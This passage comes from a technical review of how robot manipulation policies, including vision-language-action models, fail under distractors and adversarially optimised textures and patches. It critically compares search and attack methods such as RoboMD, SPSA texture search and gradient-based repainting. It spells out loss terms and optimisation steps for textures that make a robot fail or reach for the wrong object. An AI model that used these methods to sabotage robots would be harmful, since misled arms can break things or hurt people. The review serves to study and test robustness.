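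where m is a fixed margin. With m = 1, two failures 0.4 apart cost 0.4, and training pulls them together. A failure and a success 0.4 apart cost 0.6, and training pushes them away from each other until they are at least 1 apart.

The agent then explores this space without running the robot at all. It chooses a point, finds the nearest known rollout, and takes that rollout's outcome as its own. When the outcome is a failure, the reward is

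reward = K / (1 + penalty) − 5 · repeats

where K is a constant and the penalty grows with the distance from known rollouts. The second term discourages the agent from choosing the same point again and again. To judge a change that nobody has tried, the tester converts its image and description to a point and asks how likely the agent is to go there.

This needs far fewer policy runs than Q-DEG, which runs the policy in every scene it proposes, but it depends on similar scenes having similar outcomes. That could be a serious problem for distractor placement, because shifting a mug by a few centimetres barely changes the image but can move it into or out of a positional blind spot. The known rollouts also come from changes that people already suspected would cause trouble, which limits how surprising the results can be. Training pulls all failures together regardless of cause, so the space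 is better suited to predicting failure than to distinguishing kinds of failure.

On the other hand, RoboMD learns from rollouts alone, while Q-DEG needs the policy's activations and a simulator in which it can set every parameter. Sagar and colleagues could therefore also try RoboMD on a physical arm.

They tested it in the Robosuite simulator on tasks such as lifting a cube, stacking and threading. In the main comparison, each method saw 500 pairs of a successful and a failed case and had to rank them correctly, so guessing would score 50 per cent. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that RoboMD uses, and A2C and SAC are alternatives to it:

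| Method | Lifting | Square nut on a peg | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD with PPO | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| A2C | 74.2% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| SAC | 51.2% | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0% | 24.6% | 57.4% |

The vision-language models are weak baselines because they are old and had only videos and a description, whereas the agents had learned from the policy's successes and failures. Qwen2-VL's 24.6 per cent is also well below what guessing would give. Reversing all its answers would give 75.4 per cent, so it may have misunderstood the question, or the scoring may have counted missing answers as wrong. The comparison with A2C is more informative, and the lead there is four to eight percentage points.

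For changes absent from the training data, accuracy ranged from 61 to 80 per cent across four simulated tasks. Each figure covers only 21 changes, which gives a standard error of about ten points, so the lowest may be no better than chance. On a real UR5e arm, RoboMD correctly ranked four objects by how likely the robot was to fail with them, including a piece of bread absent from its training data. This is encouraging, but if the order of the other three was already known, a random guess would have placed the bread correctly one time in four.

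Sagar and colleagues also used RoboMD to choose training data for a policy that lifts a cube. The policy's accuracy rose from 67.9 to 92.8 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent after training on all the known failures, which used seven times as much data. It reached only 75.4 per cent with the same amount of data from three failures that RoboMD hadn't selected. These figures seem to vary a lot between training runs, though. Going from five failures to six lowered the accuracy from 81.3 to 64.8 per cent, below where it started.

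The 21 changes in the lifting task altered the colours of the cube, table and robot, the sizes of the cube and table, and the lighting. None added or moved a distractor, so this task did not test RoboMD's accuracy on distractor placement.

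## Searching for surface textures that mislead the policy

Specifying a distractor's position takes two numbers, but specifying the texture in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, a pattern wrapped round a small ball, takes 49,152, because each of its 128 × 128 pixels has three colour values. A grid search over that many numbers is infeasible. Standard CMA-ES is also impractical because its covariance matrix would have about 1.2 billion distinct entries.

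There are three ways to search for a misleading texture. The first is to search only a few colours or a library of ordinary materials such as wood and marble. A plain colour takes only three numbers to describe, as in Zhao and colleagues' search, and testing 100 materials with 20 rollouts each takes 2,000 rollouts. The second is to let every pixel vary and use rollouts to estimate how to change them. The third is to compute a gradient for every pixel using a policy whose weights are available, then test the finished texture on other policies. A library limits the search to surfaces that a robot might actually encounter. Pixel searches reveal more about what an attacker could do, because they can produce patterns that aren't found on products for sale.

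### A pattern found from rollouts alone

To measure the effect of each pixel separately, a search would have to change the pixels one at a time, which would take tens of thousands of rollouts for a single step. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes every number at once:

1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for each of the 49,152 numbers. Call this list Δ.
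2. Run the policy with the texture P + cΔ on the ball, then with P − cΔ. The step c starts at 0.01, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.
3. Work out the loss in each run, L₊ and L₋, and estimate the gradient as (L₊ − L₋) / 2c · Δ.
4. Move the texture a small distance against this gradient.

Suppose the losses are 0.50 and 0.46. The estimate is then +2 for every number with Δ = +1 and −2 for the rest. With the paper's learning rate of 0.001, each number moves by 0.002 towards the texture that had the lower loss. Most of that movement is useless, because two rollouts aren't enough to tell which pixels made the difference. Over thousands of steps, the useless parts should largely cancel while the useful part adds up.

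The loss has four weighted terms:

- task failure (0.45), which rewards textures that turn a success into a failure
- deviation (0.30), the distance between the gripper's paths with and without the ball, with later moments counting more
- shaking (0.20), how sharply the arm changes direction from one moment to the next
- regularisation (0.05), a penalty on strong colours and on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels

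The printed formulas for task failure and deviation have the wrong sign. The search lowers the loss, so these formulas would make the policy succeed more often and stay closer to its normal path. This is presumably a misprint, because the paper describes the opposite aim.

The heavy weight on task failure also makes the search noisy. If one of the two rollouts fails by bad luck, the losses differ by 0.45, and every colour value moves by about 0.02, more than ten times as far as in the example above. A random change of 0.01 in each colour value is hardly visible, so the direction of many steps is probably random.

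The search made up for this by running many rollouts. It ran 500 iterations for each combination of two policies and 13 tasks, and each iteration also included a run without the ball. The total was as many as 39,000 rollouts, compared with 500 for one of Eva-VLA's searches over position. The search took about a week on one GPU.

The policies were π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA model with 1.2 billion parameters, both controlling a two-armed robot in a simulator called RoboTwin. The ball had a radius of 3 cm and stood in a random place in each evaluation. These are the average failure rates over the 13 tasks, calculated from the results for each task because the paper's own averages don't quite match them:

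| Policy | Scene | No ball | Ball with optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Clean desktop | 40% | 73% |
| RDT | Random lighting, materials and clutter | 67% | 98% |
| π0 | Clean desktop | 23% | 63% |
| π0 | Random lighting, materials and clutter | 64% | 98% |

The comparison doesn't include a plain ball, so some of these failures might have happened with any ball on the table. An and colleagues' π0 failed 27 per cent of the time with an ordinary distractor somewhere in the workspace. But *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* also tested textures optimised with only one term of the loss, which can serve as a rough control. A ball optimised only to make the arm shake lowered success by 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with 31 to 40 for the full method. Unless the weaker texture helped the policies, a plain ball can't account for more than about 12 points, so the pattern must cause most of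 the drop in success.

The ball lowered success by 31 to 40 points when it was placed where all three cameras could see it, but by only 14 to 19 points where just one camera could.

The physical results are harder to believe. On a real two-armed Aloha robot, with a 3D-printed ball, the failure rate over five tasks rose from 57 to 82 per cent for RDT and from 40 to 72 per cent for π0. For each policy and task, the paper divides the drop in success on the real robot by the drop in simulation, and all ten ratios lie between 79 and 84 per cent. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but even with 100 per condition, chance alone would give each ratio a standard error of 13 to 26 points, so the ratios should vary far more.

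### Gradients through a second renderer

With access to a policy's weights, a single gradient calculation can give the effect of every texture pixel on the policy's action. The gradient has to pass through the renderer as well as the policy, which ordinary simulators don't allow.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, fill this gap with a second renderer that does supply gradients, and *UniTexture* and *Beyond the Patch* use the same trick. The simulator draws the whole scene, the second renderer draws only the repainted object from the same camera position, and a mask pastes the object into the scene:

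image = mask · (repainted object) + (1 − mask) · (simulator's picture)

The program works out the gradient for the surface colours from the gradient for the pixels. On a bowl whose surface is made of small triangles, a pixel's colour is a blend of the colours at the three corners of its triangle, for example 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If making the pixel redder by 0.1 raises the policy's upward command by 0.004, then making the first corner redder by 0.1 raises the command by half as much, 0.002, through that pixel. The program adds up these contributions over all the pixels and pictures in which the corner's colour appears.

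The two renderers must produce matching images, or the search may exploit a difference in lighting that disappears when the finished texture is used in the simulator. Chen and colleagues copy the object's pose, the camera and the lighting from the simulator. With the original texture, pasting in the object this way changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. *UniTexture* adjusts the second renderer's lights and materials until the original object looks the same in both, then keeps those settings fixed.

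Paint doesn't affect how objects collide, which makes textures easier to optimise this way than positions. It does change the arm's movements, though, and therefore what the camera sees next. The gradients leave that effect out and cover only how the texture changes the policy's action in each picture. *Beyond the Patch* partly makes up for this by taking its pictures from short rollouts with the current texture on the object. None of the three methods computes the gradient of task failure itself, so each needs a substitute:

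| Method | Repainted object | What the loss asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The object that the robot has to handle | Actions far from the normal ones, or close to a chosen wrong path |
| *UniTexture* | A plate or a bowl, with one texture for ten tasks | A particular movement, usually upwards |
| *Beyond the Patch* | An object that the robot should ignore | Movement towards that object |

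### Repainting the object the robot has to handle

Chen and colleagues give more weight to pictures from moments when the view changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. In one rollout, a picture from the grasp counted 4.5 times as much as one from the beginning. OpenVLA failed 88.1 per cent of the time with this weighting and 82.1 per cent with equal weights. They also store colours only at the corners of the triangles, which leaves far fewer numbers to optimise and produces smoother patterns.

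These are the average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites when the loss simply asks for abnormal actions:

| Model | Original texture | Random noise | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

The paper's highest failure rate is 96.7 per cent, for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial with a texture that steers the gripper towards the wrong place. The rate with the original texture is 15.6 per cent.

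This is much cleaner evidence than the results for the ball, because the object keeps its shape and starting position and so can't block the arm any more than before. The noise column shows that an unfamiliar surface isn't enough to cause such high failure rates, so the specific pattern must cause most of the increase in failures.

*UniTexture* points out that Chen and colleagues optimise a separate texture for each task. A real bowl can have only one, whatever the robot has to do with it. *UniTexture* therefore optimises a single texture over all ten tasks in a suite, and this lowers the average success rate from 90.0 to 48.4 per cent. The failure rates break down as follows:

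| Model and suite | Unchanged scene | Noise on plate | Noise on bowl | Optimised plate | Optimised bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 16% | 20% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 20% | 33% | 38% | 42% | 71% |
| π0.5, Spatial | 1% | 3% | 2% | 67% | 60% |
| π0.5, Goal | 3% | 3% | 5% | 23% | 28% |

Noise greatly reduces OpenVLA's performance, particularly when applied to the bowl, but barely affects π0.5. Testing only random patterns would therefore make π0.5 seem almost insensitive to the bowl's appearance. Each figure comes from 100 rollouts, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, such as the nine-point gap between noise and the optimised texture for OpenVLA with the plate in LIBERO-Goal.

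Minimizing the loss should produce a texture that makes the policy command an upward movement. To check whether it does, *UniTexture* compares the policy's action with the action it would have chosen at the same moment without the new texture. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5's upward command rose by 0.11 with the plate and 0.18 with the bowl, on a scale from −1 to 1. OpenVLA's command shifted slightly downwards with the bowl, although its failure rate rose most in this case, so the texture disrupted the policy without producing the intended upward movement.

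How vulnerable a policy appears also depends heavily on the direction in which the texture pushes it. For the plate in LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 failed 67 per cent of the time with a texture optimised to push it upwards, but only 9 per cent with one optimised to push it downwards. The robot has to move down to grasp something anyway, so a downward push often does no harm. Testing only the downward push would have badly underestimated the worst case.

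### Painting an object that attracts the gripper

*Beyond the Patch* is closer to distractor placement because it changes the texture of an object the robot should ignore. A small policy with a camera on the gripper has to reach a can of soup, and the search looks for a texture on a mustard bottle that makes the gripper go to the bottle instead.

The loss has a term for the angle between the gripper's heading and the direction of the bottle, and another for the distance to the bottle. A third is meant to shift saliency, an estimate of how strongly each part of the image influences the action, from the can to the bottle. The search starts with distant views, which show only broad areas of colour, and later uses closer views to add fine detail. The finished texture made the policy miss the can in 81.8 per cent of rollouts, compared with 75.4 per cent when the search mixed all distances from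 the start.

Every rollout started from an arrangement in which the policy could normally succeed. The gripper reached the bottle in 80.4 per cent of rollouts, so nearly all the failures were of the intended kind. With a texture designed only to cause abnormal actions, the policy missed the can 15.2 per cent of the time, because the texture left the camera's view as soon as the gripper turned away from the bottle, and the policy then recovered. This weaker texture is also a rough control for the presence of the bottle, which accounts for at most about 15 percentage points of the failure rate.

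When the camera moves, painted solid objects mislead the policy more often than flat patches do. Viewed nearly edge-on, a flat patch attracted the gripper in 11 per cent of rollouts, compared with 34 per cent for a painted solid object.

### Other networks and real objects

Someone who can't see a policy's weights can optimise a texture on a different model and hope that it carries over. The texture from *Beyond the Patch* carried over well. The search used a policy with an image network called ResNet18, and the authors then tested three policies with other networks:

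| Image network | Missed the can | Reached the painted object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (used in the search) | 81% | 79% |
| ResNet34 | 78% | 71% |
| Inception-v3 | 70% | 57% |
| VGG16 | 70% | 60% |

ResNet34 is a deeper version of ResNet18, so its result is the least surprising. All four networks are fairly small and learned to reach for the same can, so the texture's success on them doesn't show that it would work on a VLA model.

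The evidence conflicts on whether textures optimised on one VLA model also mislead another. Chen and colleagues optimised textures on OpenVLA and found that π0.5 failed with them 28 to 37 per cent of the time, depending on the suite, against 1 to 6 per cent in unchanged scenes. In *UniTexture*, π0.5 failed only 3 to 8 per cent of the time with textures from OpenVLA. The gap may arise because Chen and colleagues made each texture for a single task, while *UniTexture* used one texture for ten tasks. It may also arise because Chen and colleagues optimised their textures to cause any abnormal action, while *UniTexture* optimised for upward movement.

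Textures transferred much better in the opposite direction. In *UniTexture*, those optimised on π0.5 made OpenVLA fail 39 to 74 per cent of the time. But OpenVLA fails 47 per cent of the time in LIBERO-Spatial when the bowl has random noise on it, so it may fail on many strange patterns, however they were made.

Resisting a texture made to mislead another policy is poor evidence that a policy is safe. In LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 handled textures made to mislead OpenVLA but failed 60 to 67 per cent of the time with textures made to mislead π0.5 itself.

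*Beyond the Patch* tested a real painted cube and a real painted cylinder by placing them in front of a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. In two settings, with 30 trials for each object, the robot missed its target in 60 to 77 per cent of trials, compared with 81 to 85 per cent in simulation. It reached the painted object in 50 to 73 per cent of trials. In the first setting, the robot still missed its target in 57 per cent of trials when 40 to 70 per cent of the painted object was hidden. The published results don't include a plain cube or cylinder in the same positions, so it's hard to know how many of the misses the paint caused.

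Chen and colleagues ran 100 trials per task with a Franka arm and 3D-printed objects. The arm failed about 67 per cent of the time with their textures, compared with 41 to 57 per cent with flat adversarial patches. This favours painting the object's surface over adding a patch, but the harm from either should be measured against the arm's failure rate with ordinary objects.

### The same pattern in different places

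A texture may do harm because of its pattern, its location or the combination. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these causes by putting the same pattern in several locations in simulation.

Their pattern is a flat square, 25 cm on each side, with 50 × 50 pixels. The arm can pass through it, so it can't cause a failure by blocking the arm. They optimised it on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that builds on predictions of how the scene will change. During optimisation, the pattern lay beneath the first object the robot had to move, and the loss pushed the activations just before the action as far as possible from their normal values. They then tested the finished pattern on FastWAM and four other policies, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, without using those policies' weights.

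The following failure rates are averages over the five policies, for one of the two versions of the patch:

| Patch | Location | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4% |
| Random colours | At the target object | 19% |
| Optimised | Lower right of the table | 15% |
| Optimised | Lower left of the table | 20% |
| Optimised | Centre of the table | 28% |
| Optimised | At the target object | 62% |

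Random colours at the target do about as much harm as the optimised pattern in a corner, and the optimised pattern at the target is far worse than either. Random colours at the target add about 16 points to the failure rate, and the optimised pattern in the centre adds about 24. If those effects added up, the failure rate would be 44 per cent. The rate with the optimised pattern at the target is 18 points higher than that, and the difference must come from combining this pattern with this location.

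For every policy and both versions of the patch, moving the patch to the target lowered success by 24.5 to 44.5 points more than the most damaging of the three fixed positions did.

Part of that gap probably arises because Liu, Lin and colleagues optimised the patch for a position under an object rather than for the centre. A fairer comparison would optimise a second patch for the centre and test both patches in both positions.

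They also tested six tasks with two objects to move, and slid the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. Only 10 of 300 rollouts succeeded. In 87 per cent of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. This suggests that the patch mostly interferes with whatever is on top of it and doesn't disable the policy altogether.

These experiments compare four locations but don't search for the worst one. Zhao and colleagues' search varies object positions and table colour together, but a single colour is much simpler than a full texture. None of the texture methods described here searches for a pattern and its location jointly. One could optimise the patch for one location, map the policy's performance with that patch across the table, as An and colleagues did with a distractor, and then optimise the patch again for the worst cell. Each map would take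 980 rollouts, which is small compared with the budget for the painted ball.

### Whether ordinary surfaces are enough

Plain colours raise failure rates only slightly on average. When Chen and colleagues painted the target object green, red, yellow or blue, the failure rates of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT rose by 0.8 to 8.8 percentage points.

But each of those figures covers all ten tasks in a suite, so a rise of 8.8 points could come almost entirely from one task. Four colours are also a very small sample of the surfaces in a home or a factory.

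Randomly varying several things at once can be much more harmful. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, randomising the lighting, materials and clutter raised failures by about 26 points for RDT and 41 for π0, with no adversarial ball in the scene. On a clean desktop, the ball raised them by about 32 and 40 points respectively. The random changes were therefore roughly as damaging as the optimised texture, but the materials may have caused only a small part of that damage.

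Ordinary pictures can also cause many failures when a search chooses where to put them. Eva-VLA made π0.5 fail 46 per cent of the time with such pictures, compared with the 69 per cent that Chen and colleagues reached with a special pattern.

A tester could use the same idea with everyday materials. Trying 100 of them in each of the 49 cells of An and colleagues' grid would take 98,000 rollouts at 20 per combination. The tester could use far fewer rollouts by testing every material in one cell and every cell with one material, then testing every pairing of the ten worst materials and ten worst cells. That final step would take only 2,000 rollouts. However, this method could miss a material that is harmless in most cells but very damaging in one.

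## How the robot fails: wrong objects, stalls and missed grasps

Most of the searches record only success or failure, so a robot that picks up the wrong bottle gets the same score as one that freezes halfway. *Beyond the Patch* is an exception. It aimed to send the gripper to a painted object, so it counted how often the gripper got there.

### Sorting failed rollouts

A simulator holds the positions of the gripper and of every object at each time step, and it registers contacts. That is enough to sort most failures automatically. The thresholds below are only examples:

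| Failure | What the recording would show |
|---|---|
| Reaching for the distractor | The gripper closes within 5 cm of the distractor, with nothing else closer |
| Reaching for an empty place | The gripper closes with no object within 5 cm |
| Stopping | The gripper moves less than 1 cm in the last five seconds |
| Oscillating | The gripper travels a long way but ends up near where it began |
| Missing the grasp | The gripper closes within 5 cm of the target, but the target doesn't rise with it |
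| Misplacing the target | The target rises but comes down outside the goal |
| Colliding | The arm presses on furniture, or on an object other than the target, with more than a set force |

Oscillation produces a low ratio of the distance between a movement's start and end to the length of the path between them. A straight movement has a ratio of 1. A gripper that travels 40 cm in three seconds and ends 2 cm from where it began has a ratio of 0.05.

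One rollout can include several of these failures. For example, the gripper may nudge a mug, miss the bowl and then hover until time runs out. The first failure is usually the best clue to the cause, so the recording needs a timestamp for each one.

The failures also differ in how dangerous they are. Stopping is usually the safest, because the arm is still and somebody will notice, though it is less safe if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil. After a missed grasp, the robot often only needs to try again. Reaching for the wrong object can be worse than either, because the robot may continue the task and deliver the wrong medicine. An arm that reaches for an empty place may come down where a person has put a hand. Collisions can break things or hurt people, even in rollouts that count as successes.

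### What the searches saw

Liu and colleagues compared the gripper's path before and after each of the three kinds of change that Eva-VLA searches over, using OpenVLA on three example tasks. With rotated objects, the arm began much as usual but put the object in the wrong place. Under altered light, it made incomplete grasps and stopped early. With a picture on the table, it oscillated, occasionally lost contact with the object and drifted consistently to one side. On the real arm, they often saw jerky, oscillating movements under all three kinds of change, which they consider a risk to people nearby.

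They give no counts, so these may be typical failures or just the clearest examples. The robot's paths alone also can't confirm their explanations. For example, they attribute the incomplete grasps to a failure to detect the object, but a policy could locate the object and still lower the gripper badly. The sideways drift would be easy to investigate by moving the picture from the left of the target to the right. If the picture attracts the gripper, the drift should reverse.

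Zhao and colleagues plotted the gripper's final position in each real trial with the Kinova arm, and the failures often clustered. When the task was to grab the bowl next to the plate, the policy without search-based training frequently went to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, while the version retrained on scenes from CMA-ES often ended up to the lower right. Zhao and colleagues think these policies had overfitted to spatial patterns in their training data.

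A mismatch between the simulated and real cameras could also produce a cluster of misses, since it might shift every reach by a similar amount. The two versions missed in different directions with the same camera, which counts against a simple shift, but two policies could react differently to the same mismatch. Moving the bowl by 5 cm would help to identify the cause, because a cluster that stayed in place would suggest the policy was reaching for a remembered location, and one that moved with the bowl would suggest an error in locating it. The trials didn't use scenes from the search, so the clusters aren't evidence of how a bad distractor position affects the robot.

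### Distractors that look like the target

The simplest explanation for a reach towards the wrong object is that it resembles the right one. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, tested this on two simulated arms, a Fetch and a Jaco, which had learned to reach a red ball. The policies saw a small camera image, and some also received readings from the arm's joints. None had seen a distractor in training. The experimenters then added a blue ball, a yellow ball or a red cube, each about as wide as the target. These are the failure rates for policies trained with the simulator's normal colours:

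| Policy | No distractor | Blue ball | Yellow ball | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 22.5% |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 0% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 75.7% |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.5% | 28.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Jaco, camera and joints | 0.5% | 8.6% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green, so a policy that relies on red will respond to a yellow ball but not to a blue one. The blue ball controls for the presence of an extra object, and the other two balls cause far more failures in most rows. This is good evidence that resemblance to the target caused most of the failures, although the results don't show whether the arm went to the distractor or somewhere else.

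Training with random colours and textures on everything except the target nearly removed the problem. For those policies, no distractor raised the failure rate by more than seven percentage points.

Dai and colleagues also moved the distractor between nine places and concluded from the small standard deviations that its location hardly mattered. Their averages cast doubt on this. In the main test, Jaco policies with joint readings and randomised training succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the red cube in view, but the best of these policies averaged only 46 per cent over the nine places. For the matching Fetch policies, the figures were 96 and 49 per cent. Either the distractor lowered success much more at most of the nine places than at the original one, or something else about the test had changed.

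These were small networks trained from scratch in 2019, and the results from *LIBERO-VPro* suggest that resemblance may matter less for VLA models. Resemblance alone also doesn't explain why a distractor is harmless in one place and harmful in another when the camera can see it in both. An and colleagues didn't vary the distractor's appearance, so their maps can't show how much it mattered. Repeating a map with an object of the same size but a different colour and shape would show this.

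### Remembered positions

A policy may also learn where the target usually stands and go there without checking. LIBERO makes this easy because its test scenes differ only slightly from the training scenes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes more in *LIBERO-PRO*. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper still closed where the bottle normally stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the robot's movement.

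The empty grasp is weaker evidence than it seems, because every demonstration includes a grasp and the policy never had a chance to learn what to do when the target is missing. Moving the target is a better test because the task still has a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues report that even small shifts sent the gripper to the old position. Success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

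According to *RageVLA* (2026), each step of 0.1 in the *LIBERO-PRO* test files corresponds to 7 cm. On that scale, OpenVLA and π0 failed at shifts of about 14 cm and π0.5 at about 28 cm. A policy may fail at shifts of that size even if it sees the target perfectly well, because it has never learned the movement needed to get there. To test this explanation, one would have to count how often the gripper went to the old position and how often it headed for the new one but fell short. Zhou and colleagues describe the gripper going to the old position but don't give a count.

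According to *RageVLA*, the position test on the *LIBERO-PRO* leaderboard makes objects swap places. A gripper that goes to the target's remembered position then finds another object there, so the rollout looks as if the policy mistook that object for the target. The 7 cm steps avoid this because they move only the target, but they exist for just one group of ten tasks.

Newer policies still do badly when objects swap places. In *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), a policy trained on ordinary LIBERO tasks succeeded 18 per cent of the time when positions changed, compared with 72 per cent when the objects themselves changed and 93 per cent when the instruction was reworded.

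None of this directly explains the positional blind spots. The target stays put in An and colleagues' tests, so a policy that simply moved to a memorized position would succeed wherever the distractor was, as long as nothing blocked the arm. Memorized positions can explain a blind spot only if the distractor changes which memorized movement the policy performs. For example, a mug standing where another training task's target usually stands might trigger the movement for that task. The gripper should then end up near that position, which is easy to check in a recording.

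### Camera and background as cues

The policy may reproduce the wrong movement from training because of something else in the image. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a policy relies on a feature that coincided with the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such shortcuts in LIBERO. They trained each policy on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing a different range of camera angles with a different group of object positions. At test time they combined the camera angles of one set with the object positions of the other. A policy that had learned to infer the position from the camera angle would then go to the wrong place.

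They also worked out how strong the link between camera angle and position is. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of positions and of camera angles within each set, measured in bits. With one position and one angle per set, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle completely determines the position. With four equally likely positions and four equally likely angles per set, each of the four terms is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The angle still shows which set a picture belongs to, but that leaves four possible positions, so the policy has to use other information to choose between them.

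In the experiments, policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the new combinations when the sets were narrow or far apart. Wider or closer sets usually reduced this reliance, and in some cases the policies began to succeed. But variety helped only when it didn't create new links. Giving each task its own camera angle increased the number of angles from two to ten, but it also linked each angle to a task, and one small VLA model's success rate fell to zero.

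On a real arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two objects, each filmed from a different camera. When they switched the cameras, the policy succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both cameras raised this to 75 per cent. Some of that gain may come from having more data, but computer-generated views of the existing demonstrations also raised the success rate to 55 per cent, which suggests that breaking the link between object and camera was an important cause.

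These experiments show that policies learn shortcuts when the training data contain them. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from large, mixed datasets. They also didn't test distractors. The camera and the table stay fixed in An and colleagues' maps, so a background cue can make failures depend on the distractor's position only if the distractor hides or alters the cue. If a mug causes failures by covering one corner of a stove, a flat patch over the same corner in the camera image should cause them too.

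### Unfamiliar images and growing errors

A distractor may also cause failures just by making the image unlike anything in the training data. The first error can be tiny, but if each step makes the existing error 5 per cent larger, 1 mm grows to 1.6 mm after ten steps and 13 cm after 100. By then the arm is somewhere no demonstration covered, and it may hover, oscillate or close its gripper on nothing.

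*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that changes to the object layout cut the success rate of its policy, w²VLA, by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to the policy's limited ability to adapt its movements to placements outside the training data. This is plausible, but the success rate alone is equally consistent with the policy having memorised object positions.

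The same tests suggest that unfamiliarity in general isn't enough to cause failure. Noise in the camera image changes every pixel, yet it lowered w²VLA's score by only about half a point. But π0 lost 14.8 points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 20.4, so whether unfamiliarity alone causes failure may depend on the policy.

None of the studies described here directly tests whether errors grow in this way after a distractor appears. In a simulator, an experimenter could easily test this by running the policy with the distractor in a bad place, pausing after two seconds, deleting the distractor and letting the policy continue. If the policy recovers, the failure depended on having the distractor in view. If it still fails, the arm was already in a position that the policy couldn't handle. Repeating the test with different pause times would show when the rollout becomes unrecoverable. In *Beyond the Patch*,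 some rollouts recovered once a weaker texture had left the camera's view, which suggests that early errors don't always grow.

### Changing one part of the image at a time

A more general test is to change one part of the image and see whether the policy's actions change. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) does this with a method called BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA", which needs no access to the policy's weights:

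1. Find the regions of the image that don't matter for the task.
2. Compute the policy's next few actions from the original image.
3. Alter one of those regions and compute the actions again.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, use an image editor to change that region before the policy acts.
5. Repeat for the other regions.

If a policy starts from random noise, some of the difference between its outputs for the two images will come from that noise. A tester should use the same starting noise for both images, or compare the difference with the one between two runs on the same image with different noise.

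A policy's sensitivity to a region of the image does not reliably predict whether an object there will make it fail. Dai and colleagues covered parts of the image in a similar way and compared the policies' sensitivity with their success rates. Of the two Jaco policies trained with normal colours, one was highly sensitive to the region with the red cube and the other hardly at all, yet the cube lowered success by more than 70 points for both. How the region is altered also matters, because some policies mistook a blurred patch for the target. Dai and colleagues therefore covered regions with part of an average image instead.

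BYOVLA's last step, editing the camera image, may be more useful for studying blind spots than its measure of sensitivity. If the editor removes a mug from the image but the mug stays on the table, it is still an obstacle but the policy can't see it, like a simulated object without its visual mesh. Any failures that disappear must have come from the mug's appearance. However, the edited image has to look natural, or it will create a new distraction.

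### Blind spots that stay put and blind spots that move

The proposed causes predict different things when the target moves:

| Cause | Where the blind spot should be | If the target moves |
|---|---|---|
| The distractor blocks the arm | Along the arm's path to the target or the goal | It moves with the path |
| The distractor looks like the target | Anywhere in clear view, perhaps mostly where targets stood in training | It probably stays, but vanishes if the distractor looks different |
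| The distractor sets off a remembered movement | Where objects stood in other training tasks | It stays |
| The distractor hides a background cue | Wherever it covers the cue in the image | It stays, but shifts if the camera moves |
| The view becomes unfamiliar during the grasp | Around the target | It moves with the target |

Mapping two LIBERO-Spatial tasks separately could show whether a blind spot stays in place or follows the target bowl. The suite's ten tasks put the bowl in different places, all covered by the training data. This matters because policies often fail when the target is moved to an arbitrary new place, even without a distractor. The two maps would take 1,960 rollouts with An and colleagues' method. A blind spot that stays in the same place in both maps would suggest a remembered movement or a hidden cue. One that follows the bowl would suggest blocking or an unfamiliar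 view during the grasp, and contact records could help to distinguish between those two causes.

The only clue in the existing maps is that blind spots differ between policies, which rules out neither remembered positions nor blocking. Even if remembered positions were the whole explanation, policies trained on the same demonstrations could have different blind spots, because they can remember different parts of the data. Sorting the failed rollouts in each blind spot by where the gripper first went wrong would help distinguish the two explanations, and would need no new search if the recordings still exist.

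## Random clutter tests compared with worst-case search

Most tests of manipulation policies in clutter draw scenes at random instead of searching for bad ones. The tester runs the policy, usually once per scene, and reports the share of rollouts that fail. This share estimates the policy's average failure rate over the distribution of scenes used in the test.

### How random tests choose distractors and textures

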